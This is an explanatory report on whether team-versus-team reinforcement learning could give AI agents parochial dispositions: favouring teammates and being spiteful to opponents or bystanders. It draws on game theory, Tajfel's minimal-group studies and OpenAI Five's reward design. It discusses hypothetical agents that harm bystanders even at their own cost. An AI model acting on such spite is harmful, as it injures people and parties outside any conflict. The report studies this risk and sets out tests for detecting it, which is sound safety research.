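# Does team-versus-team training teach AI agents to favour teammates and harm outsiders?

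## Teams, opponents and outsiders: what the question means

Some artificial agents learn to act by playing team games against other teams. For example, OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play the five-against-five video game Dota 2. Its players learned to work together and were rewarded for beating the other team. Suppose a developer puts a player like this in a world with a character who is on neither team and competes with nobody. The agent might walk past. It might attack, because in its matches everyone outside its team was an enemy. It might share supplies with the character, as it did with its teammates, or wander aimlessly, because nothing in its training resembled the situation.

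Here, "outsider" covers both opponents, who belong to the team an agent is playing against, and strangers, who are bystanders. Researchers ask how trained agents would treat outsiders because such agents may end up working among many parties who are neither allies nor rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, raises the possibility that competitive training selects for conflict-prone traits, as evolution may have selected for spite towards out-groups in people. The practical worry is about fights that leave everyone worse off. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent which values another's loss has less reason to settle, because destructive conflict deters it less and victory rewards it more.

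### How agents learn to play for a team

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that whatever led to higher rewards becomes more likely. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no advice on how to play. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Part of a policy, put into words, might be "if health is low and an enemy is close, retreat". In practice, the rule is usually stored as numbers in a neural network. Its behaviour in a new situation is hard to predict, largely because nobody wrote the rule down.

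In self-play, an agent learns by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The Go program AlphaGo relied on this method. Because a long match yields only one result, at the end, developers often add a shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate events such as gaining gold.

The games differ in whether everyone can do well at once. In a team zero-sum game, whatever one team gains the other loses. Capture the flag is an example if all that counts is which team wins. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so they can all gain or all lose. For example, two crews fishing the same lake each want a bigger catch today, but both will go hungry next year if neither holds back. Trade and road traffic are more like mixed-motive games, and a habit that wins zero-sum games could do damage there.

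### Helping, withholding and harming

People who call agents "tribal" often conflate three kinds of behaviour: helping teammates, withholding help from outsiders, and harming outsiders even at a loss to themselves. An agent can help its teammates without doing either of the other two, just as a person can be devoted to her family and still be polite to strangers.

A little notation keeps them apart. Espín, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, an experiment in a Spanish mentoring programme, describe a person's choices by the formula U = x + γy. Here x is the person's own payoff, y is the partner's payoff, and γ is a weight that depends on which group the partner belongs to. A positive γ means altruism, zero means indifference and a negative γ means spite. With four parties instead of two, the formula becomes

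U = s·S + t·T + o·O + b·B

where the capitals stand for the gains of the agent itself (S), its teammates (T), its opponents (O) and bystanders (B), and the small letters are the welfare weights on those gains. The weight on self can stay at 1 as the unit of measurement. The numbers below are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Pattern | Self | Teammates | Opponents | Bystanders | Gives up 1 point to give a bystander 10? | Gives up 1 point to take 10 from a bystander? |
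|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism with goodwill | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Favouritism with indifference | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Favouritism with hostility | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | No | Yes |

All three agents favour their teammates equally, so we can't tell from how an agent treats its own side how it would treat a stranger. The indifferent agent and the hostile one both refuse to help a stranger. To tell them apart, we have to offer them the chance to give up something of their own to harm the stranger. An agent can also weight opponents and bystanders differently. For example, an agent with a weight of −0.2 on opponents and 0 on bystanders would be hostile to opponents but indifferent to bystanders.

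A welfare weight summarises an agent's choices and does not measure its feelings. An agent with a weight of −0.2 on bystanders chooses as if it gained a fifth of a point for each point they lost.

Even an agent that gives up points to harm another may not be hostile, if the harm gains it something that the points do not record. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get a chance to make their opponent lose 100 points, undetectably and at no loss to themselves. A player who cares only about points has no reason to do it. If the organisers reward rank, though, every player should do it, and should even sacrifice a few points of its own for the chance, since it can rank higher when a rival loses points. Such a player might be indifferent to others.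 Hostility in the strict sense requires harm that brings one's own group no gain, so an experimenter has to know what the agent stood to win before calling it hostile.

### A disposition or a way of playing

*Multi-Agent Risks* distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its dispositions, which the survey likens to character traits. Dispositions can be largely independent of the agent's assigned goal but still affect how it pursues that goal. For example, skill at ambushes is a capability, while a readiness to ambush people when nothing is at stake would be a disposition. Macé and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they define spite as being intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences. Their definition excludes punishing a cheat to stop him cheating, but it includes valuing harm to agents because they belong to a particular group, which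 they call group-specific spite.

During a zero-sum match, an agent that is indifferent to its opponents looks the same as one that is hostile to them, because both try to beat them by the same means. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to move the agent to a different game and add a bystander. The agent should have to give up some of its own reward to harm the bystander, and the bystander's fate should not otherwise affect the agent's score or its team's. If the agent keeps harming the bystander, and does so again with new labels and new surroundings while still helping its teammates, it has a parochial disposition, meaning that it favours its in-group and is hostile to outsiders even beyond the game in which it learned to do so. If it stops doing harm once it gains nothing from it, the behaviour was a strategy specific to the original game.

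There are awkward cases in between. A policy fixed at the end of training might attack the bystander by reflex, because the bystander looks like the opponents of a thousand earlier matches. That would be harm outside the game, at a cost and for no gain, and yet calling it hostility seems too strong. Changing the price helps here. An agent with a weight of −0.2 on bystanders gives up 1 point to take 10 from one, but does not give up 3, whereas a reflex has no reason to respond to the price at all. (A reflex could still hurt somebody, of course, and for the person hurt the distinction is academic.)

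Beliefs also complicate the question. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of economic games with human players, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) note that it is unclear how far people favour their own group because they care more about its members, and how far because they expect its members to behave differently. The same uncertainty applies to a trained agent. If all its past opponents attacked on sight, it could sensibly strike first without any ill will. Self-defence would not explain an attack on a bystander who plainly cannot strike back.

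Hardly anyone had run tests of this kind when *Multi-Agent Risks* appeared in February 2025. The survey describes two questions as "largely unanswered": whether agents trained on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents trained on absolute performance, and whether any such effect persists after further training or in tasks unlike the original ones.

### Tajfel's experiment with arbitrary groups

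Much of the later work, with people and with machines, borrows a design from the social psychologist Henri Tajfel. He wanted to know whether people discriminate between groups that have no history, quarrel or contact. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how 14- and 15-year-olds guessed the number of dots on a screen or said whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each participant privately that his answers had placed him in a particular group, though they had actually assigned the groups at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of anonymous others by choosing from tables of possible splits. Nobody could award money to himself.

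Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that participants favoured their own group. They found most clearly that participants tried to make the gap between the groups as wide as possible, even when this meant less for their own side. In terms of welfare weights, this is hostility, because participants acted as though a gain for the other group were a loss. Suppose someone can choose either 10 points for each group or 8 for their own group and 2 for the other. If they choose the 8 and 2, they act as though a point for the other group were worth less than minus a quarter of a point for their own.

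Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, explain the schoolboys' choices differently. They argue that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and so want their own group to compare well with others. In the experiment, money was the only basis for comparison. On this explanation, the schoolboys resemble the players in Oesterheld's ranked tournament, whose goal was to be ahead and who could get there through the other side's losses. The two explanations predict the same choices in the experiment and differ only where harming the other group cannot improve the comparison.

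The finding also has limits. Tajfel and Turner report that fairness influenced the choices too. Critics suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the "appropriate" way to behave, and that very few had guessed the hypothesis. This only partly answers the objection, because people do not always know why they did something. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a study that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* found that participants rarely picked the option that openly favoured their own group at the other's expense. They were much more willing to choose the largest total benefit when it suited their own side. Real but administrative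 groups sometimes produce no favouritism on average. Of the 194 young adults whom Espín and colleagues studied, 68 per cent treated a partner from their own training centre and one from another centre alike, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

The design is easy to copy, since it needs only labels and a table of payoffs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave a version of it to 64 agents built on language models. In their tables, every gain for one recipient was a loss for the other. An agent that cared about its own group and was indifferent to the other would therefore favour its own group, as a hostile agent would, so favouritism alone cannot show whether an agent was hostile or indifferent to the other group.

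### The rival answers

One answer is that team-versus-team training instils parochialism. Macé and colleagues argue that where hurting others reliably raises the score, a learning system can use it as a stand-in for reward, so training may produce a motive to hurt others as readily as a motive to win. They suggest that training which combines group structure with scarce resources, or with selection for a group's relative success, could affect machines as conflict between groups may have affected human ancestors. The doubtful step in this argument is from a useful stand-in to a lasting goal. They call it very unclear how an AI system's eventual goals relate to the environments in which it trained, and they say it would count against their argument if networks with long training in mixed-motive games were found never to form motives that depend on whether other agents get what they want.

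A more modest answer is that the training teaches only how to play the game. Matches contain no bystanders and never offer the chance to do harm for no advantage, so the reward doesn't push the weight b up or down. On this view, calling the agent hostile mistakes skill for character. This is probably the natural default, but it doesn't show that the agent will be neutral towards outsiders. If nothing in training fixes b, it need not be zero, and the agent's behaviour towards a stranger depends on how its policy happens to extend to new cases.

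The hopeful answer is that these agents also learn to share, wait for one another and give up personal gains for the team, and that developers can perhaps extend this behaviour to outsiders. *Multi-Agent Risks* predicts that agents are more likely to learn cooperative dispositions when training rewards cooperation, and proposes ordering the training tasks so that harder forms of cooperation build on easier ones. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Muzafer Sherif's account of an experiment on people, offers a partial precedent. Competition between groups led to contempt and avoidance, and shared goals that the groups could reach only by working together then reduced the tension. The loyalty that members had learned inside their own groups did not spread to the other group without these new goals, so the experiment supports the claim that cooperation can be extended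 to outsiders, but not that this happens by itself.

More than one of these answers could be true of the same agent. It might be generous to new teammates, hostile to anything resembling its old opponents, and indifferent to everyone else.

This report presents the evidence from most to least direct. It starts with the reward and what it can and cannot distinguish. It then covers agents trained in team games, learning agents that researchers put into groups in games where everyone can gain, and agents built on language models, which also carry over what they learned from human writing. Evolutionary models and experiments with people come last. They provide the most evidence about hostility to outsiders, but they concern creatures shaped by natural selection and life among other people, so their results apply to a game-playing program only by analogy.

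## What a team-versus-team reward asks for and what it leaves open

*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) defines a team zero-sum game as one between a team of n players and a team of m players. Each player picks an action, and a function u assigns a number to the combination of actions. Every player on the first team receives u, and every player on the second receives −u. In a five-a-side match worth 1 point, all five winners get 1, including any who died so that the team could win, and all five losers get −1.

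The mathematical study of these games goes back at least to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which considers a team facing a single adversary in games that last one move. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) covers games that last many moves, as video games do. At each step the game is in some state, which in a video game would include everyone's position and health. The players' actions together determine the chances of each possible next state. Rewards arrive at every step, with later ones counting for less. Teammates always receive equal rewards, and the team's rewards and the adversary's add up to zero.

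### Why teammates lose by acting separately

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game that amounts to matching coins. Two teammates and an adversary each choose heads or tails without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. If the teammates can consult a shared coin toss that the adversary cannot see, they can both play whichever side it shows and score in half the rounds on average, whatever the adversary does. Without the shared toss, they have to randomise separately, and the most they can guarantee is to score in a quarter of the rounds on average, by each playing heads half the time.

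That pair of strategies is a team-maxmin equilibrium. Each teammate randomises independently, and together they secure the highest payoff the team can guarantee against the adversary's best reply. The teammates may agree in advance on the probabilities each will use, but they can't coordinate their random choices. The pair is also part of a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and Basilico and colleagues note that no other Nash equilibrium is better for the team.

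Other equilibria are worse for the team. Suppose both teammates always play heads and the adversary always plays tails. The team scores 0, and neither teammate can improve the score alone, since switching to tails only produces a mismatch with the partner. Two agents that learn separately could get stuck here. The team gets from 0 to a quarter, and from a quarter to a half, by coordinating better, regardless of how the teammates feel about the adversary.

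A team can score much less when its members act separately. Basilico and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a team that can synchronise its actions scores m^(n−2) times as much as one that can't, where m is the number of actions each player has and n is the number of players, including the adversary. For five teammates with ten actions each, facing one adversary, that worst-case ratio is 10,000. In games with randomly generated payoffs, however, the average loss was small, with a ratio of around 1.15 in three-player games with many actions. Games designed to reward joint attacks may well be closer to the worst case, but this is a guess.

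When two teams compete, coordination within each team can decide the result. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, construct a game in which every player picks 0 or 1. A team whose members all pick the same number beats a team whose members don't. If both teams are unanimous, one side wins when their numbers match and the other wins when they differ. If neither is unanimous, they tie. Schulman and Vazirani use this game to measure how much a team gains by committing to its strategy last. Between two single players the gain is zero, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. For teams of k players with two actions each, it can reach 2(1 − 2^(1−k)) when payoffs run from −1 to 1. That is 1 for pairs and 1.875 for teams of five, out of a possible 2. If each team could coordinate perfectly, it would act as a single player and the gain would be zero.

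The reward strongly encourages agents to coordinate with their teammates, and they may not need to communicate to do so. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) proves that a team facing one adversary can learn an approximate equilibrium if the players take turns updating their policies. Each player needs to see only the state of the game and its own rewards, and does not have to care about its partners.

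### Why winning play cannot reveal the weight on opponents

Now let T stand for the whole team's total, including the agent's own share. The opponents' total is −T. Suppose the agent gives its own side's total a weight of 1 and the opponents' total a weight of β, which is negative for hostility and positive for goodwill. It then maximises

T + β(−T) = (1 − β)T.

A hostile agent with β = −0.2 maximises 1.2T, an indifferent one maximises T, and a mildly benevolent one with β = 0.2 maximises 0.8T. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which of two outcomes scores higher, or which of two gambles has the higher average score. The three agents therefore prefer the same moves in every match, though they may break ties differently. An agent with β = 1 doesn't care who wins, and one with β above 1 tries to lose. Success in matches rules out values of 1 or more, but it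 can't distinguish hostile agents from indifferent or mildly benevolent ones.

Evolutionary theorists use a similar weight. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes Morgan and Steiglitz's "degree of spite", the fraction of an opponent's payoff that they subtract from a player's own. In a symmetric zero-sum game, full spite merely doubles every payoff.

Loyalty to teammates is hidden in the same way. In a five-a-side match where each winner gets 1 and each loser gets −1, an agent with weights of 1 on itself, t on each teammate and o on each opponent values a win at 1 + 4t − 5o. The three agents in the earlier table of welfare weights all had t = 0.5, so the hostile agent values a win at 4, the indifferent one at 3 and the one with goodwill at 2. A purely selfish agent values it at 1. All four want to win and would cover a teammate's retreat whenever doing so helps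 the team win. So when teammates share one reward, even self-sacrifice during a match is poor evidence that an agent cares about them.

The argument holds even if the points don't add up to exactly zero, as long as no outcome is better than another for both sides. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) discusses a long-standing theorem that any game in which two players always rank outcomes in opposite orders is a zero-sum game with rescaled payoffs. If we treat each team as a single player, the opponents' total becomes −λT plus a constant, for some positive λ, and the agent maximises (1 − λβ)T plus a constant. The cut-off for β moves from 1 to 1/λ. Below it, the agent still maximises T, so the weight stays hidden.

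Agents that play identically in matches may behave differently afterwards. An agent with β = −1 cares only about the margin between the two sides. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that players who care only about the difference between their payoffs turn any two-person game into a zero-sum one. In other games, such an agent would give up some of its own points to widen the gap, as the schoolboys in Tajfel's experiment did.

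Hargreaves Heap and Seven distinguish this from another habit, maximin, which is choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Maximin is sound play in a two-player zero-sum game, so an agent could plausibly learn it there and apply it in other settings. It might then refuse a joint venture because the partner could back out, and look unfriendly, without being willing to give up any of its own reward to hurt anyone. In some games that Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct, though, two maximin players each do better than two players at a Nash equilibrium. A researcher who finds that a game-trained agent cooperates badly with strangers should therefore check for caution before concluding that it is hostile.

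### Adding a bystander

If the agent also gives weight b to a bystander's gain B, it maximises (1 − β)T + bB. In a match without bystanders, B never changes, so b does not affect what the agent does.

A related result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an agent that moves to an environment where some actions have different effects. If the training data meet a certain condition and the two environments differ in enough places, the data barely constrain the inferred reward in the new environment. For any true reward, there is another that fits the training data equally well and can have any values where the effects have changed. A trained game player that meets its first bystander is in a similar position, although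 the theorem concerns what an observer can infer, not what a network learns.

To see how the weights would affect the agent's behaviour, suppose it meets a trader between matches whose stock is worth 10 points to him. Smashing the stock would lose the agent's team 1 point and have no other effect on either team. A hostile agent with b = −0.2 would gain −1 + 0.2 × 10 = 1 from smashing it and so would do it, while an indifferent or benevolent agent would leave the stock alone.

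The table compares this choice with three others. Each entry shows what the agent gains, by its own weights, from acting instead of walking on.

| Choice | Hostile (b = −0.2) | Indifferent (b = 0) | Benevolent (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smash the stock at a cost of 1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Smash it at no cost | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Smash it and gain 3 in loot | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| Save it from a fire at a cost of 1 | −3 | −1 | +1 |

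If there is loot worth 3, all three agents rob the trader, even the benevolent one, so we can't tell from a profitable robbery which kind of agent committed it. If smashing doesn't lower an agent's reward, an indifferent agent might do it by accident or for no reason. An experimenter needs to test a rescue that lowers the agent's reward as well as an attack that does, because only the rescue separates the benevolent agent from the indifferent one.

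An agent that refuses to attack the trader may still be hostile to him. It gives up 1 point to smash his stock only if b is below −0.1, so an agent with b = −0.05 leaves the stock alone but would still give up 1 point to destroy something worth 30 points to him. Running the test during a match also changes how much the agent loses by attacking, because each point its team loses is a point its opponents gain. With β = −0.2, losing 1 point counts as losing 1.2, so an agent that is hostile to its opponents is slightly less willing to give up points to hurt anyone else.

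### What breaks the equivalence

Real training setups are rarely pure contests over a single result. Developers often add shaped rewards, which both teams can collect at once. Suppose each side gets a point for every unit of gold it mines, on top of the points for winning. An agent can either mine 1 more unit or stop its opponents from mining 6, and neither choice affects who wins. The hostile agent, with β = −0.2, values mining at 1 and blocking at 1.2, so it blocks. The indifferent and benevolent agents mine, so the weight on opponents does affect behaviour here. If the reward counts only the agent's own gold, training also discourages blocking, because an agent that blocks gives up a point.

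Developers can reverse that push by subtracting the opponents' shaped reward from the agent's own, as OpenAI did for Dota 2. Blocking then earns 6 and mining earns 1. The game is zero-sum again, and the agent learns to act as a hostile agent would, though it may still care only about its own reward. Macé and colleagues suggest reducing the pressure towards spite by selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance. By the arithmetic above, this helps only when both sides can gain at once, because the two measures rank outcomes identically in a contest where only winning counts. Macé and colleagues also propose replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, which would help in those contests too.

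A game with draws is still zero-sum if each side gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) calls games scored this way "chess-like" and counts them as zero-sum. Football leagues award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so a decisive match produces 3 points in all and a draw only 2. Suppose a team can settle for a draw or risk an attack that leads to either a win or a loss. An indifferent agent attacks if its chance of winning is above 33 per cent. The hostile agent with β = −0.2 attacks only above about 39 per cent, because a draw gives the opponents fewer points on average than an attack would. The benevolent agent with β = 0.2 attacks above 25 per cent. An observer with enough matches could in principle estimate β from these choices, though a cautious agent would look much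 like a hostile one.

If teams are shuffled between matches, an agent that had learned to harm particular individuals would sometimes harm its own teammates, and training would correct this. Shuffling would not remove hostility towards whoever is on the other team in the current match, because that hostility never lowers the team's reward.

Developers can also put bystanders into the training matches. If attacking bystanders wastes time or ammunition, policies that attack them will win less often, and training will tend to remove the habit. This training won't produce goodwill towards bystanders, because the agent gets no reward for rescuing them.

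### Which rule learning prefers

Different policies can earn the same reward, and the learning algorithm may favour some over others. Everyone in a match is either a teammate or an opponent, so an agent that harms anyone not marked as a teammate wins as often as one that harms opponents only when it helps. The first rule is simpler, so if learning favours simple rules, the agent may well learn that one and apply it to bystanders too.

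Macé and colleagues make a similar point about punishment. An agent might come to value punishing others for its own sake because that is simpler to learn than working out when punishment helps. They also describe two accounts of how training forms goals, without claiming to know which is right. In one, an agent picks up rough motives early on that later become lasting goals, so early training in simple fights could still affect an agent that later learns subtler play. In the other, the order of events matters little, and the outcome depends on what the training rewards and which solutions the network tends to find.

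Team membership is only one of many inputs to a winning policy. Good players ignore most opponents most of the time. A player who chases a harmless opponent across the map while the other side takes the flag loses matches, so the policy also has to account for how far away an opponent is, how dangerous it is and what it is carrying.

Suppose an agent gives each nearby character 3 points for being outside its team, 1 for being armed and 1 for carrying the flag, and attacks anyone who scores 4 or more. It attacks opponents who are armed or carrying the flag and ignores the rest. It also ignores the unarmed trader, who scores 3, but it would attack an armed passer-by. A cruder agent gives 4 points for being outside the team, so it attacks everyone who isn't a teammate. If every opponent in training is armed, the two agents behave identically and earn the same reward. If many opponents are unarmed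 and attacking them wastes time, the cruder agent loses more often, and training pushes it towards the more selective rule. How far training teaches indiscriminate attack may therefore depend on how often agents meet outsiders who aren't worth attacking, even if those outsiders are all opponents.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how developers represent other characters in the network's inputs. If a single input records whether a character is a teammate, the trader is marked "no", just like an opponent. If neutral characters have a separate input, it was zero in every training match, so training never adjusted the connections leading from it. The agent's response to the trader may then depend partly on the random starting values of those connections.

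We also can't assume that training ends at ideal play. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium with two players on each side is PPAD-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. They also cite earlier work in which certain natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. These are worst-case results, and a particular game may be much easier, but the details of training could still affect which policy an agent learns.

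The formalism does not establish whether the objection or the reply is right. It shows that the indiscriminate rule and the selective one earn the same reward wherever they lead to the same actions, but it does not explain how a network generalises to someone it has never encountered. Macé and colleagues say they would learn more from experiments in which researchers design training environments to instil a particular motive and then check whether the trained systems behave as predicted elsewhere.

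## Dota 2: how OpenAI Five was rewarded and what it learned

OpenAI Five is useful evidence here because OpenAI published how much reward its agents earned for each event, and thousands of people played alongside the agents as well as against them. OpenAI trained it between June 2018 and April 2019 and then retired it, and far more capable systems have appeared since.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Each side also has a stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, which walk towards the enemy base and attack any enemies they meet. Players collect gold and experience, mostly by killing things, and use them to make their heroes stronger. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the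 map near its own units and buildings.

### Five copies of one network

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a single neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. Five identical copies of the network played as a team, each controlling one hero. The copies received almost the same information, plus an input showing which hero each one controlled. The heroes in an early version had no explicit channel for communicating (OpenAI, 2018), but in the final version the copies pooled part of their processed observations.

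The network learned by self-play, without recordings of human matches. The latest version played against itself in 80 per cent of training games and against older versions in the rest. Playing older versions was meant to keep it from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer used. The system chose an older version less often once the latest one could beat it reliably.

In most training games, the same network played both teams. OpenAI also drew the heroes for each game at random from a small pool, so a hero could be a teammate in one match and an opponent in the next. Like any shuffling of teams, this discouraged hostility to particular heroes, but not to the current opponents.

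### What earned reward

Each hero on the winning team received 5 points. OpenAI also gave shaped rewards for events that experienced players generally consider good or bad. Its developers chose the weights at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards. Some of the weights are listed below.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
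| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Killing a creep on one's own side | 0.15 | The hero who kills it |

The last entry is a small, direct reward for an action players take to stop the enemy from collecting the gold.

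Heroes become much stronger during a match, so late events would otherwise have produced most of the reward. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by a factor that shrank to 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty, and so on.

Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version without shaped rewards, so its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. They measured skill with a rating called TrueSkill, on which random play scores 0 and a simple hand-written program scores a little over 100. A player rated about 8 points above its opponent wins roughly 80 per cent of games. This version reached 155. It learned more slowly and played the opening badly, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game, so the agents could evidently learn some teamwork from the result of the match alone.

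### Team spirit

When a team wins a fight, the learning algorithm has to work out which of the five heroes' actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. OpenAI managed it with a parameter called team spirit, written τ, which sets how far the heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns a raw reward ρ_i, and ρ̄ is the average raw reward on its team, then the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

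At τ = 0, each hero keeps whatever it earns. At τ = 1, all five receive the average.

OpenAI wanted the whole team to succeed, so it aimed to end training at τ = 1, but it started the main run at 0.3 and raised τ from there to 1. Early in training, heroes act almost at random. If they share all their rewards, a hero that does something sensible may still lose reward because a teammate wandered into the enemy base and died. Sharing less gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions, so it can learn basic skills sooner.

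Berner and colleagues tested this by training small versions with different fixed values of τ. The version with no sharing learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125. Versions with τ at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the 0.5 version reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. They expected full sharing to work best later in training, but these runs covered only the early part, and OpenAI Five itself finished above 250. They also couldn't repeat every run, so small differences between settings may be chance.

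Full sharing may not have been necessary. After the project ended, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, raising τ only to 0.8. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of their games. But Rerun also avoided months of changes to the rules and the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of τ.

The "team spirit" parameter, τ, changes only the reward, although its name suggests a character trait. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) likewise describes it as a way of managing credit assignment. When the professional commentator Blitz saw an early version play, he said it felt like "five selfless players". At high values of τ, a selfish agent would have looked much the same, because it received nearly a fifth of everything its teammates earned. Shared information also contributed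 to this impression. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on how fair such contests are, relays one critic's complaint that the agents played like a team with telepathy.

OpenAI briefly tried picking one of four values of τ at random for each training game and letting the agent see it, hoping to encourage both selfless and selfish styles of play. It soon dropped the idea because it did not seem to help. We could have learned more about loyalty from this experiment, but Berner and colleagues do not report whether the heroes treated one another differently depending on the value.

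### Subtracting the enemy's reward

After sharing rewards within each team, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Suppose one hero on the first team earns 2 points, one hero on the second team loses 1, and the other eight earn 0. The teams' averages are 0.4 and −0.2, so the subtraction adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the first team and takes 0.4 from every hero on the second.

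| Team spirit | Hero who earned 2 | Each of its teammates | Hero who lost 1 | Each of its teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| τ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| τ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The ten rewards always add up to zero. Each hero on the first team gets 0.2 from the enemy's loss whatever the value of τ, even when teammates share no rewards. OpenAI could have used either full sharing or the subtraction on its own.

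For events credited to a single hero, such as gaining gold, the same arithmetic gives a hero's own points a weight of 1 − 0.8τ in its reward, each teammate's points 0.2τ and each opponent's −0.2. The main run began at τ = 0.3, where these weights were 0.76, 0.06 and −0.2, so a hero gained more than three times as much from an opponent losing a point as from a teammate earning one. By the end, at τ = 1, it gained equally from both.

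The trained agent's own welfare weights could differ from these reward weights. Still, if agents keep the rough motives they pick up early, as one of Macé and colleagues' two accounts of training holds, OpenAI Five had more reason to learn to hurt enemies than to help friends while its motives were forming. On their other account, the early reward weights are no evidence about the final agent.

OpenAI said it used the subtraction to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams do well. Without it, the two teams could have kept to their own halves of the map and collected gold without fighting. If each hero gathered 1,000 units, each would have earned 6 points, but the subtraction reduces that to zero. The agents therefore never trained in a situation where leaving an opponent alone could benefit both sides.

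### Killing heroes

Killing an enemy hero had a direct weight of −0.6. OpenAI made this deduction to keep the total reward for a kill from being too high, since a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, both of which earn reward. A hundred units of gold are enough to cancel the deduction. The killer's team also benefits from the penalty for dying. The victim loses 1 point, which lowers its team's average by 0.2. Because that average is subtracted from the reward of each player on the killer's side, each of them gains 0.2.

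OpenAI penalised the kill itself, although killing still increased an agent's total reward. The penalty counts a little against the idea that the designers trained the agents to value killing for its own sake. But the learning algorithm received only the total. An agent that wanted the gold from a kill would have acted the same way as one that wanted the enemy dead, so kills cannot reveal hostility, and neither can winning play in general.

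It is hard to infer a motive from play. In a match against the professional team OG, for example, OpenAI Five's heroes had almost destroyed an enemy tower when a few human players arrived to defend it. Most of the heroes left the tower and chased the defenders a fair distance away. This might look vindictive in a person, but it could equally have been a sound attempt to win gold or to remove the defenders before returning to the tower.

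Berner and colleagues say that a trained agent's intentions are often hard to infer. They trained small separate networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether a hero would help destroy a given building. For the heroes in the chase, the predicted probability dropped when they turned away from the tower. This method can show when an agent's plan changes, but nobody used it to check whether the agent placed anything like a value on an opponent's losses.

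The agents also learned to choose when to fight, rather than attack every enemy on sight. Early in training they favoured large group battles, which either won the match quickly or left them too far behind to recover. Later versions still fought large battles when they were ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing.

### Neutral creatures

For each unit on the map, the network received inputs showing whether the unit was on its team and whether it was neutral, so the agent did not have to infer which units were teammates from their behaviour. The same hero could be an ally or an enemy, depending on its label.

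Dota 2 also has creatures that belong to neither team, and players kill them for gold. The strongest, Roshan, stays in one place, and teams have to go there to fight it. Killing it usually takes a risky effort by the whole team, but it drops a valuable item. OpenAI gave every hero on the team 5 points when the team got that item, as many as for winning the match.

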